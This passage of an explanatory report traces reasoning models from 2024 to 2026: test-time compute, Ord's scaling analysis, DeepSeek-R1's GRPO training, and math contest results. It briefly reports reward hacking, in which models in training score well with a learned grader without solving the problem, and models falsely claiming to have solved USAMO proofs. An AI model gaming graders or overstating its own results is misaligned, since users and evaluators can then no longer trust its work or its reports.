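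Snell and colleagues then compared their model with one about 14 times larger that answered once. To make the comparison fair, they gave both the same total compute for training and use. Training a model with *N* parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on *T* tokens takes about 6*NT* operations, and writing *G* tokens takes about 2*NG*. A model *M* times larger multiplies both. The small model can therefore spend the difference on its answers and write

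*M* + 3(*M* − 1)*T*/*G*

times as many tokens. For *M* = 14 this allows about 258 times as many tokens if the model will write only 0.16 tokens for each token of training text, but only 16 times as many if it will write 22. So the more a model is in use, the weaker the case for a small model that works longer. With light use, test-time compute beat the larger model on easy and medium problems. On the hardest fifth, no method made much progress, and the larger model was the better buy.

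GPT-4o failed more than nine AIME attempts in ten, so most of those problems were probably in its own hardest group. Given this experiment, the small gain from voting is expected. o1's training must have brought problems within reach, so that extra compute could then help.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length more directly in *s1*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open conventional model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors and raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 50.0% (eight problems to 15). The researchers then controlled how long the model reasoned. They shortened its reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, and lengthened it by blocking that marker and adding the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecked its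 work.

Forced to continue in this way, the model reached 56.7% on the AIME, after which its score went flat and it sometimes fell into repetitive loops. The extension was worth two problems out of 30, which could easily be chance. The same trick applied twice left the MATH score at 93.0% and added two points on GPQA Diamond. Voting among 64 attempts by the original Qwen model did not catch up with the trained one. The gain from training was therefore clear, while the gain from pushing chains beyond their natural length was small. (The experiment copies another model's reasoning, so it can't show what reinforcement learning would have added.)

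Once chains of reasoning became very long, running 16 attempts in parallel and scoring them step by step gave better returns than a longer chain or a vote. When asked for up to 512 steps, the model exceeded its maximum text length on 12 of the 30 answers.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) makes the strongest case for scorers. With a step scorer and a well-chosen division of compute, a model with half a billion parameters beat GPT-4o on both MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, and one with seven billion beat o1. The win over o1 is more impressive, because GPT-4o does poorly on the AIME, and it weakens any claim that only o1's kind of training could have produced o1's scores. The method is still less general than a long chain of thought, because it needs a scorer that works for the subject. The researchers also found that the best strategy changed with the model, the scorer and the difficulty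 of the problem.

### Where longer chains stop helping

Later studies examined whether a chain of thought can be too long. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that each additional stretch of reasoning helped less as the budget grew. It also found that longer reasoning was associated with models abandoning correct answers they had reached along the way.

Such findings are easy to misread because models write longer chains on harder problems. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this effect when they kept sampling until the model produced a chain below some length limit. Tighter limits gave higher scores, probably because short chains are those in which the model started on the right track. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of difficulty for several small open models. Accuracy among chains still running fell after about 2,000 tokens because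 the chains on easier problems had already finished. Accuracy can therefore fall with length even if extra reasoning harms hardly any individual answer.

ARC Prize saw the same pattern in the released o3, whose wrong answers tended to use more tokens. On puzzles that o3 solved at both its medium and high settings, the high setting consistently used more tokens, so much of the compute in a high-effort run goes to questions that didn't need it. ARC Prize (2025), in its review of that year's results, gives an extreme case from Google's Gemini 3 family, where one version solved a puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens and another used 138,000 on it.

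Among the leading models of 2026, more effort still helped up to a point. *GIM* (2026) treated each model at each effort setting as a separate test-taker and placed them all on one ability scale, measured in logits (log-odds units). Going from low to high effort raised ability by 0.62 logits for GPT-5 and 0.92 for Claude 4.6 Opus, about as much as the difference between two leading models. For GPT-5.4 Pro, going from high to extra-high effort added 0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero.

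### Ord's case that most of the gain was test-time compute

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reasoning training had mainly made it possible to use more computation on each answer. (Inference means running a finished model.) To compare a reasoning model with the conventional model behind it, he followed Ho and Berg in assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added.

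Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score at several reasoning budgets against the logarithm of its token count and drew a line through the points. The older model's score lay slightly below that line. The gap at the older model's token count is the new model's improvement at equal length, which he attributed to training. He attributed the rest of the rise, which came from using longer chains of thought, to test-time compute.

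| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME, a test that imitates the AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ho and Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data and split the gain roughly evenly between training and longer thinking. They measured gains by how much more ordinary training compute a conventional model would need to reach the same score. They found that reasoning was worth about ten times the compute, with a plausible range from one to 100. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so a factor of ten is about 20 months of progress. Ho and Berg attributed to training everything Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained with its long chains of thought switched off. But, as they acknowledged, it still wrote two to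 three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of that gain came from longer output. Ord's method corrects for this difference in length.

Ord's percentages depend on the order in which he adds training and longer chains. He adds training first, which gives it 8% of the credit on the Mock AIME. OpenAI's AIME figures for GPT-4o and o1 allow something close to the reverse order. Giving the old model more compute first, through voting, accounts for four of the 65 points, which leaves 94% of the credit for training. The model pairs differ, and voting is a poor substitute for a longer chain, but the contrast is too large for those differences to explain. Most of the gain came from combining the two, since the old model could do little with extra compute and the training was worth little without it. Ord's account allows for this, since he describes the training as what taught the model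 to use chains up to 30 times as long. His main concern is the cost of the extra compute, which recurs with every answer.

In November, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* examined the effect of more reinforcement learning on a model that already reasons. On OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times the test-time compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. That is a gain of 1.4 in log-odds per tenfold increase, close to the 1.5 for o1 on ARC-AGI-1. On the companion chart, 100 times the compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. This slope was half as steep, so ten times the reinforcement learning raised the score about as much as three times the tokens per answer. Ord checked this by comparing o3 with o1. OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times the compute, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same scores. GPT-5 likewise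 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on GPQA Diamond, though Ord could only presume that its training compute had also increased tenfold.

### The reply from falling prices

Ord's argument is about the cost of a new score on the day it appears, but a similar score can cost much less a year later. Willison quotes ARC Prize's December 2025 announcement that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per task. A year earlier, the o3 preview had scored 88% at an estimated $4,500, so the cost per task had fallen by a factor of about 390.

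That factor overstates the fall in cost in two ways. It would be about 290 with ARC Prize's first cost estimate for the preview, about $3,400. The starting point was also the preview's least efficient setting, in which the last 12 points took 172 times as much compute as all the earlier points. Even so, the choice of baseline can't explain all of a fall this large. A limit of, say, $15 per puzzle would have delayed the result by a year at most.

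Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts much of his analysis but disputes that the burden lasts, since the cost of any fixed level of ability falls quickly. It also calls the data on reinforcement learning thin and says that developers have probably become much more efficient at it since o3. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog summary of Epoch AI's figures, gives an example of the falling cost. On a set of university-level mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million tokens at high effort in April 2025 to score about 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed five million for the same score. The saving in money also depends on the price of each model's tokens.

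How fast prices have fallen depends on whether one counts the price per token or the price of running a whole test. According to Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, the price per token of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and across six tests the rate ranged from nine-fold to 900-fold a year. These figures don't account for reasoning models writing many more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the price of running whole tests, including GPQA Diamond and the Mock AIME, and found declines of about five to ten times a year. They also found that much recent progress had been possible only with more expensive models, which is Ord's point.

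Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection. A model uses more compute on a longer job, just as a person would use more hours, and this is no sign of diminishing returns. On this view, cost should be measured as a fraction of what a person would charge. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models completing larger tasks at a similar fraction, but it illustrates the idea with made-up curves and gives no measurements. The objection has little force for the four tests here because their questions stay the same size. On ARC-AGI-1, the cost fell from about 900 times a person's for the preview's larger run to a little over twice a person's for GPT-5.2 Pro. The released o3, which scored lower, cost a tenth as much as a person.

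The compute spent on each answer explains much of why the jump came so early. It explains less of the jump itself, because later models reached the same scores with far less compute, which GPT-4o could not have done.

### The forecast of a slowdown

Spending more per answer was easy at first because conventional models had been cheap to run. *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), an OpenAI researcher's slides for a Stanford course, puts the cost of an ordinary ChatGPT query at under a penny. Reinforcement learning also had room to grow because it started with a very small share of training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (Josh You, May 2025) considered what would happen when that room ran out.

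Josh You started from the tenfold increase in training compute from o1 to o3, which almost certainly referred to the reasoning stage. The two models were about four months apart. He had no figure for o1, so he used the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, about 6 × 10²³ operations, as a guide. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ operations in total, a gap of a little over two tenfold steps. If reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with total training compute within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress might slow as well.

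Ord's slopes suggest how large that slowdown could be. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added about 15 points in the middle of the AIME scale. Three such increases a year would add about 45 points, while a fourfold increase a year would add about nine. Ord was more pessimistic in November 2025. He estimated that developers had increased reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and that another million-fold increase would multiply that cost by a million. He expected cheap scaling to produce perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5.

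The compute part of You's forecast held up well. In July 2025, two months after he wrote, xAI showed a chart at the launch of Grok 4 in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as ordinary training. In November, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite at that level but probably close. Total compute has since grown at near the expected rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing four-fold a year and OpenAI's three-fold, though these figures include the cost of serving customers.

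The predicted slowdown in progress is harder to find. In Epoch AI's tests on FrontierMath Tier 4, the number of problems solved almost doubled from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025. The counts are small, but scores on the hardest tier were rising quickly at about the time easy scaling was expected to end. Josh You had written that progress might have come mostly from better data and algorithms, in which case models could keep improving quickly after the growth in compute slowed. Between April and December 2025, the number of tokens needed for a fixed score fell, which fits that possibility better than it fits an explanation based only on more compute.

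## November 2024 to mid-2025: how quickly other developers matched o1

OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought partly to protect its competitive advantage, but other developers caught up within months. On November 20, 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek put online DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, a free reasoning model that showed users its reasoning as it worked. DeepSeek (2024) described its AIME and MATH results as o1-preview level and published a chart in which the AIME score rose steadily with the length of the reasoning. A post from the same day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, rated the model stronger than o1-preview on mathematics, similar on coding and weaker on other tasks. The poster had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind.

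A week later Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview, which Willison thought was clearly inspired by OpenAI's work on o1. In December Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which The Decoder saw as Google's answer to o1-mini.

### The timeline

The table below counts days from two releases, o1-preview and the full o1. Epoch AI dates the full o1 to December 17, though ChatGPT subscribers had it from early December. The scores for DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and the December version of o1 come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek. Google's scores come from *Gemini Thinks Faster*.

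| Model | Date | Days after o1-preview | Days after full o1 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Sept 12, 2024 | 0 | – | 44.6% | 73.3% | 135.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | Nov 20, 2024 | 69 | 27 before | – | – | – |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Nov 27, 2024 | 76 | 20 before | 50.0% | 54.5% | – |
| o1 | Dec 17, 2024 | 96 | 0 | 79.2% | 75.7% | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Dec 19, 2024 | 98 | 2 | 35.5% | 58.6% | – |
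| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 20, 2025 | 130 | 34 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 139.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (update) | Jan 21, 2025 | 131 | 35 | 73.3% | 74.2% | 136.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 24, 2025 | 165 | 69 | – | – | 141.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 31, 2025 | 200 | 104 | – | – | 144.6 |
| Grok 3 | Apr 9, 2025 | 209 | 113 | – | – | 139.1 |

A dash means none of these sources gives a number. The last three dates come from Epoch AI. xAI announced Grok 3 in February, so the April date is probably when developers could first use it in their own software. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, also belongs on the list because it announced its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in the same week as DeepSeek-R1.

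On the AIME, DeepSeek-R1 matched the full o1 about a month after developers could use o1, and a little over four months after OpenAI published o1's first scores. The two models' scores differ by 0.6 points, which is less than one problem. But DeepSeek used the AIME as its main validation set, so it chose between training methods partly by their AIME scores. This probably inflates R1's score on the exam slightly.

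Developers took longer to match o1 on other tests. R1 scored four points below o1 on GPQA Diamond and three points below it on the ECI, where the two models' 90% ranges do not quite overlap. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google was the first to pass o1 on the ECI, after 104 days. Anthropic took 156 days, xAI 204 and Alibaba 220. These counts are approximate because each ECI score is uncertain by a point or two.

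Scores in early announcements should also be treated with some caution. Qwen reported 65.2% on GPQA for QwQ-32B-Preview, while DeepSeek measured 54.5% for the same model on the Diamond questions. The two companies may have used different questions or settings, but the gap is large.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and an account of its training, so outsiders could see in some detail how a developer gets from a conventional model to scores like o1's. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had trained only to continue text, using 14.8 trillion tokens. That model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token.

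DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from this base by reinforcement learning alone. It prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer. A program rewarded correct final answers and adherence to this format, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. The program compared mathematics answers with known ones and ran tests on code. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It also avoided using a neural network to grade the mathematics and code problems, because a model in training tends to find ways to score well with such a grader without solving the problem.

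The update rule is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and DeepSeek researchers had published it in early 2024, before o1. At each step the model makes 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Attempt *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ, and its advantage is the reward relative to the other attempts at the same question:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*

where *m* is the mean of the 16 rewards and *s* their standard deviation. Suppose, to keep it simple, that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, they all equal the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

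Training then adjusts the model to increase, averaged over questions,

*J* = (1/16) Σᵢ [ min( *ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ , clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*ᵢ ) − *β* × *D* ].

Here *ρ*ᵢ is the probability that the adjusted model would write attempt *i*, divided by the probability under the version that wrote it. The product *ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ grows when good attempts become more likely and bad ones less likely. The clip function holds *ρ*ᵢ between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*, so moving it outside that range in one update brings no extra benefit. *D* measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps, and *β* (0.001) sets the size of the penalty for this. An older method, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to predict how each attempt will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

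Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero's single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A vote among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Its accuracy on the hardest level of MATH rose from about 55% to 90%.

The answers also grew longer, although no reward depended on length. The word "wait", which often marks where the model reviews its work, was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped. So R1-Zero's improvement, like o1's, depended partly on the model being able to write longer answers.

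R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four further stages, alternating supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 75.8% | 46.6% |
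| R1, stage 1 | Supervised, a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| R1, stage 3 | Supervised, about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning, reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% |

For stage 1, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational first-person style, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more of it in the same way. The model's AIME score fell by 19 points and recovered only over the remaining stages. About three quarters of the examples in stage 3 were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek kept only the stage 2 model's correct attempts. R1 scored less than two points above R1-Zero on the AIME and four points below it on GPQA. Nearly all of the gain in mathematics came from the pure reinforcement learning, and the stages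 after it mostly made the model more usable.

In September 2025 Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, whose supplementary material gave the training cost for the first time. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per graphics processor, the total was $294,000: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $82,000 for R1 and $10,000 for creating the supervised data. That excludes trial runs on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, as well as the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The reasoning training therefore cost about 5% as much as the base model.

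### Small models and cheap copies

DeepSeek also tested how much of R1's ability it could pass on to smaller models through distillation. It trained open models from Alibaba and Meta to imitate the 800,000 examples from stage 3. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, three times GPT-4o's score, but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME and 62.1% on GPQA. Distillation seems to have passed on a way of working through problems much better than it passed on knowledge of science.

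DeepSeek also applied its reinforcement learning directly to the same 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. After more than 10,000 steps, the model scored 47.0% on the AIME, about the same as QwQ-32B-Preview and 26 points below the distilled version. For a model of this size, training on R1's answers worked much better than direct reinforcement learning and took far less compute.

The s1 experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues almost doubled a conventional model's AIME score with even less computing. Training took 26 minutes, or about seven processor-hours, which would cost $14 at the rental rate DeepSeek assumed. R1 took about 147,000 processor-hours. But the $14 covered only the last step. The Alibaba model that s1 started from already solved more AIME problems than the best American conventional model of 2024, and a Google model had written the worked solutions that s1 learned to imitate.

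Such solutions became easier to get after January 2025. R1's licence allows anyone to train new models on its output, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes, and several open projects set out to reproduce its training. In March 2025, 174 days after o1-preview, Qwen released the final version of QwQ-32B and described it as comparable to R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters. Qwen credited reinforcement learning applied to a strong base model (quoted in Willison, 2025). DeepSeek's own disappointing result with 32 billion parameters therefore probably did not reflect a limit on what models of that size can do.

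### Why it took months and not years

One explanation is that the base models already had the ability and a simple training method brought it out. DeepSeek argues that V3-Base had been trained on so much mathematics and code that it could already produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning then picked out the good ones. The low cost of the reasoning stage fits this explanation, as does s1's success with 1,000 examples. GRPO fits it too, because the model learns from a question only if at least one of its 16 attempts succeeds, so a base model that never solves hard problems has nothing to learn from. DeepSeek's early runs on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed in this way. The models' answers got longer but became repetitive, and their AIME scores barely moved.

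But the base model's existing abilities don't fully explain a rise from 16% to 78%. Success on easier questions can bring harder ones within reach over millions of attempts, and by the end a model may be solving problems that its base would almost never have solved. Size also isn't the only thing that matters in a base model. DeepSeek ran the same training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary chat version. The base apparently needs some competence in the subject, which a small model can get from specialised training.

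Other laboratories may also have been working on reasoning models before OpenAI announced one. Sixty-nine days is a short time to build a training system from scratch and run it, and DeepSeek already had GRPO. VentureBeat quoted Google's Demis Hassabis as saying that his company had been "pioneering these types of planning systems for over a decade", starting with its Go-playing program AlphaGo. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also announced similar models in the same week, which suggests parallel work, since neither could have copied the other.

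The case for Google is weaker. Its first reasoning model scored 35.5% on the AIME, below o1-preview, and an update 33 days later scored 73.3%. Such a fast improvement looks more like an effort to catch up with a rival than the release of a finished system held in reserve.

Copying a result is also usually easier than finding it. OpenAI had told its competitors that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked and that accuracy kept rising with computation, which is much of what a laboratory needs to know before it commits people and processors. It didn't tell them which version of the method worked. DeepSeek tried training a grader to judge each step of the reasoning, but abandoned it because the steps were hard to define and judge. It also abandoned a tree search modelled on AlphaGo, which had too many possible continuations to explore. DeepSeek reached o1's scores without the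 kind of search that Chollet suspected in o3, which makes the simpler account of o3 from OpenAI's staff more believable, though it doesn't prove what OpenAI did.

Media reports in January 2025 suggested that some people at OpenAI suspected more direct copying, in which DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's output. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3-Base's training data included many answers from OpenAI models, but it says the data ends in July 2024, before o1 came out. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning even after the release. The web answers could therefore have improved the base model, but they could hardly have shown it how o1 reasons.

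The Qwen2-Math-7B experiment started from a model that Alibaba released in August 2024, which can't have seen any of o1's output. On the 2025 AIME, which didn't exist when the base model came out, it scored 18.1% after reinforcement learning, against 4.6% for the chat version. Both scores are low, but copying from o1 can't explain the fourfold improvement. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that R1 had no OpenAI examples in its training, but he thought replications by other laboratories showed that DeepSeek's method probably didn't need them.

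These explanations probably apply to different models. Those released by January 2025 came out too soon for imitation to explain them fully, and their developers had to work out the method largely for themselves. After DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", as the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati put it in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, later developers could start from a published method and free worked solutions. All of these developers, early and late, needed a strong base model.

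### What this means for the trend

How quickly a method spreads is a separate question from how much it raises scores, so o1 could have been a large break from the trend even though six other developers matched it within six months. If conventional models had been about to reach 75% on the AIME anyway, some should have scored near that level, but none did. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16.0%. The highest comparable score is 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base as R1. According to DeepSeek's release notes, V3 was trained partly on the output of an early R1 model, so it had already gained something from reasoning training.

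R1 and V3 also allow a fairer comparison than o1 and GPT-4o, because DeepSeek disclosed that its two models share a base model. The AIME gain in log-odds is 1.8 from V3 to R1 and 2.9 from the base model to R1-Zero. The first figure probably understates the effect of reasoning training because V3 was exposed to R1's output, and the second probably overstates it because the base model had no training in answering questions. OpenAI's figures give a gain of 3.3 from GPT-4o to o1, so reasoning training accounts for most of that gain but perhaps not all of it.

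Replication also makes it harder to dismiss o1's scores as an accident of how OpenAI tested or what it trained on. DeepSeek's model reached the same AIME score as o1 with different training data. DeepSeek reports filtering out text that shared any run of ten tokens with a test question, though this doesn't catch paraphrases.

As the method spread, the frontier's higher level of performance no longer depended on one company. By July 2025, 84 days after OpenAI released o3, xAI's Grok 4 was within 0.2 points of it on the ECI. Google's best model was about a point behind.

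A more serious objection is that AI progress has always come partly from new methods, so a long enough trend line already includes advances like o1. Quick replication doesn't help answer this objection, because ordinary improvements spread quickly too. Whether o1 broke the trend depends on whether scores rose more than usual and whether the faster pace lasted.

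## 2025 and 2026: later models on mathematics and science questions

The early reasoning models set their AIME records on exams from the start of 2024, which were online before any of those models came out. A cleaner test uses questions written after a model finished training. Mathematics contests produce such questions every year, and MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, runs language models on them within hours or days of their release.

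### Contests newer than the models

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from 2025. Each model answered every question four times, and its score is the average share of right answers, without combining the four by voting. On contests that ask for a number or a formula, a program and a language model each checked the final answer, and a person reviewed any disagreements.

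The AIME and the harder Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), both from February 2025, are the most useful contests here because o1 and its first rivals were already out.

| Model | Release | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 11.7% | 5.8% |
| o1, medium setting | December 2024 | 81.7% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 70.0% | 41.7% |
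| o3-mini, high setting | January 2025 | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Top 1% of contestants | – | 84.4% | 66.8% |

From GPT-4o to o1, the gain on the 2025 AIME was 3.5 in log-odds, slightly more than the 3.3 calculated from OpenAI's own figures for the 2024 AIME. On HMMT the gain was 2.7. The September 2024 jump therefore reappeared at close to full size on problems published after OpenAI trained o1.

R1 matched o1 on the 2024 AIME but scored 12 points lower on the 2025 AIME. DeepSeek had used the AIME to choose between training methods, which probably explains some of R1's apparent parity with o1.

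Many other models also had inflated scores on the 2024 papers. To allow for differences in difficulty, Balunovic and colleagues compared models with human contestants, assuming that a model should rank at about the same percentile in both years. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than their 2025 percentile predicted, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy on HMMT was much smaller, perhaps because fewer developers train on its problems. Lemmata's *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025) was less concerned about inflation, because the first scores on the new exam were in line with those on the old one. But the 2025 papers were easier for people, whose median rose from 5 to 6, so a model with equal scores in both years may still have an inflated 2024 score.

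New contests can also contain problems similar to old ones. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. It found similar problems online for eight of the 30 AIME questions and one of the 30 HMMT questions. The first AIME problem, which asks in which number bases one number divides another, had a counterpart on the question-and-answer site Quora, and six others had counterparts on a mathematics forum.

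These near-copies can't explain o1's score. On average, o1 solved 24.5 of the 30 problems. If it solved all eight doubtful problems from memory, it still solved 16.5 of the other 22, or 75%. Most of the eight were among the easier problems, so o1 would probably have solved several of them anyway. GPT-4o solved only 3.5 problems, though its training data could have included many of the same web pages.

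Scores on these contests kept rising after o1. The released o3 reached 77.5% on HMMT, and GPT-5 reached 88.3%, a gain of 2.1 in log-odds over o1 in eight months. Both models came out after the contest, so their developers could have trained on its problems. Geometry was still a relative weakness. GPT-5 solved every algebra problem in the four answer-only contests but only 81% of the geometry problems, and most models that solved a geometry problem did so by brute-force calculation with coordinates.

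### Written proofs

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) requires full proofs of six problems over two days, whereas the AIME and HMMT accept a bare answer. Contestants qualify for the USAMO partly through the AIME. In *Proof or Bluff*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the March 2025 USAMO problems to reasoning models, starting within hours of the problems' release. The study came from the same research group as MathArena and eventually covered 11 models.

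Each model wrote four solutions to every problem. The four judges had been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. They wrote their own marking schemes because the USAMO doesn't publish any, and two of them independently marked each solution out of seven points. The judges did not know which model had written a solution, except for five models added to the study later.

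In July 2025 Balunovic and colleagues ran a similar test on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) but gave the models more help. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and human judges marked only the winner. Both contests have a maximum score of 42.

| Model | USAMO 2025, points | IMO 2025, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 16.0 |
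| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 2.9 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Grok 4 | – | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | – |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | – |

On the USAMO, seven of the 11 models scored below 5%. Of the 168 solutions those seven wrote, only one, by Grok 3, earned full marks. o3-mini had answered 87% of the 2025 AIME questions correctly but got 2% of the points on the USAMO. The USAMO problems are harder, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because the judges also found habits that can work on a test of final answers but make a proof invalid. Models checked a pattern on small cases and declared it true in general. In one problem, QwQ correctly found that every even number satisfies the conditions, then gave the single number 2 as its answer.

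Petrov and colleagues attribute this last habit to reinforcement learning that rewards a final answer in a fixed format. DeepSeek's account of R1 is consistent with this, since the company left proofs out of the training because it had no reliable way to grade them. The models were also poor at assessing their own work, and almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The exceptions were two attempts in which o3 reported that it could not find a rigorous solution.

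In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. According to the company Apolo, Google DeepMind then announced that a version of Gemini with its Deep Think mode had solved the same five. OpenAI ran its model in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and had three former IMO medallists mark the proofs. Google DeepMind used the same time limit but had the contest's own coordinators mark its proofs, so only Google DeepMind's result was official.

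Balunovic and colleagues got much lower scores from publicly available models. GPT-5, released a few weeks after the contest, did best with 38%, three points short of a bronze medal. One judge looked at some of the proofs before the tournament selected among them and guessed that scores would have been below 10% without that selection. The gold medals therefore showed what two companies could do with unreleased models and an undisclosed amount of computation. Both companies' models missed problem 6, on which all six public models also scored zero.

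Public models caught up over the following winter. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later report from the MathArena team, describes a DeepSeek model's entry in the December 2025 Putnam competition for American undergraduates. The model ran in software that had it write and check proofs repeatedly. The official jury gave it 86%, which would have placed it among the top three contestants. On the USAMO of March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 95%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%. GPT-5.5 scored 98%, but it came out in April, after the problems were public. On the 2025 USAMO, the best score was about 5%, or 25% counting Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out at about the time of the contest.

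The marking had changed too. A panel of language models marked the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. The panel's marks were almost identical to the final ones. This would not have worked in 2025, because o3-mini, acting as a judge, inflated some scores more than 20-fold.

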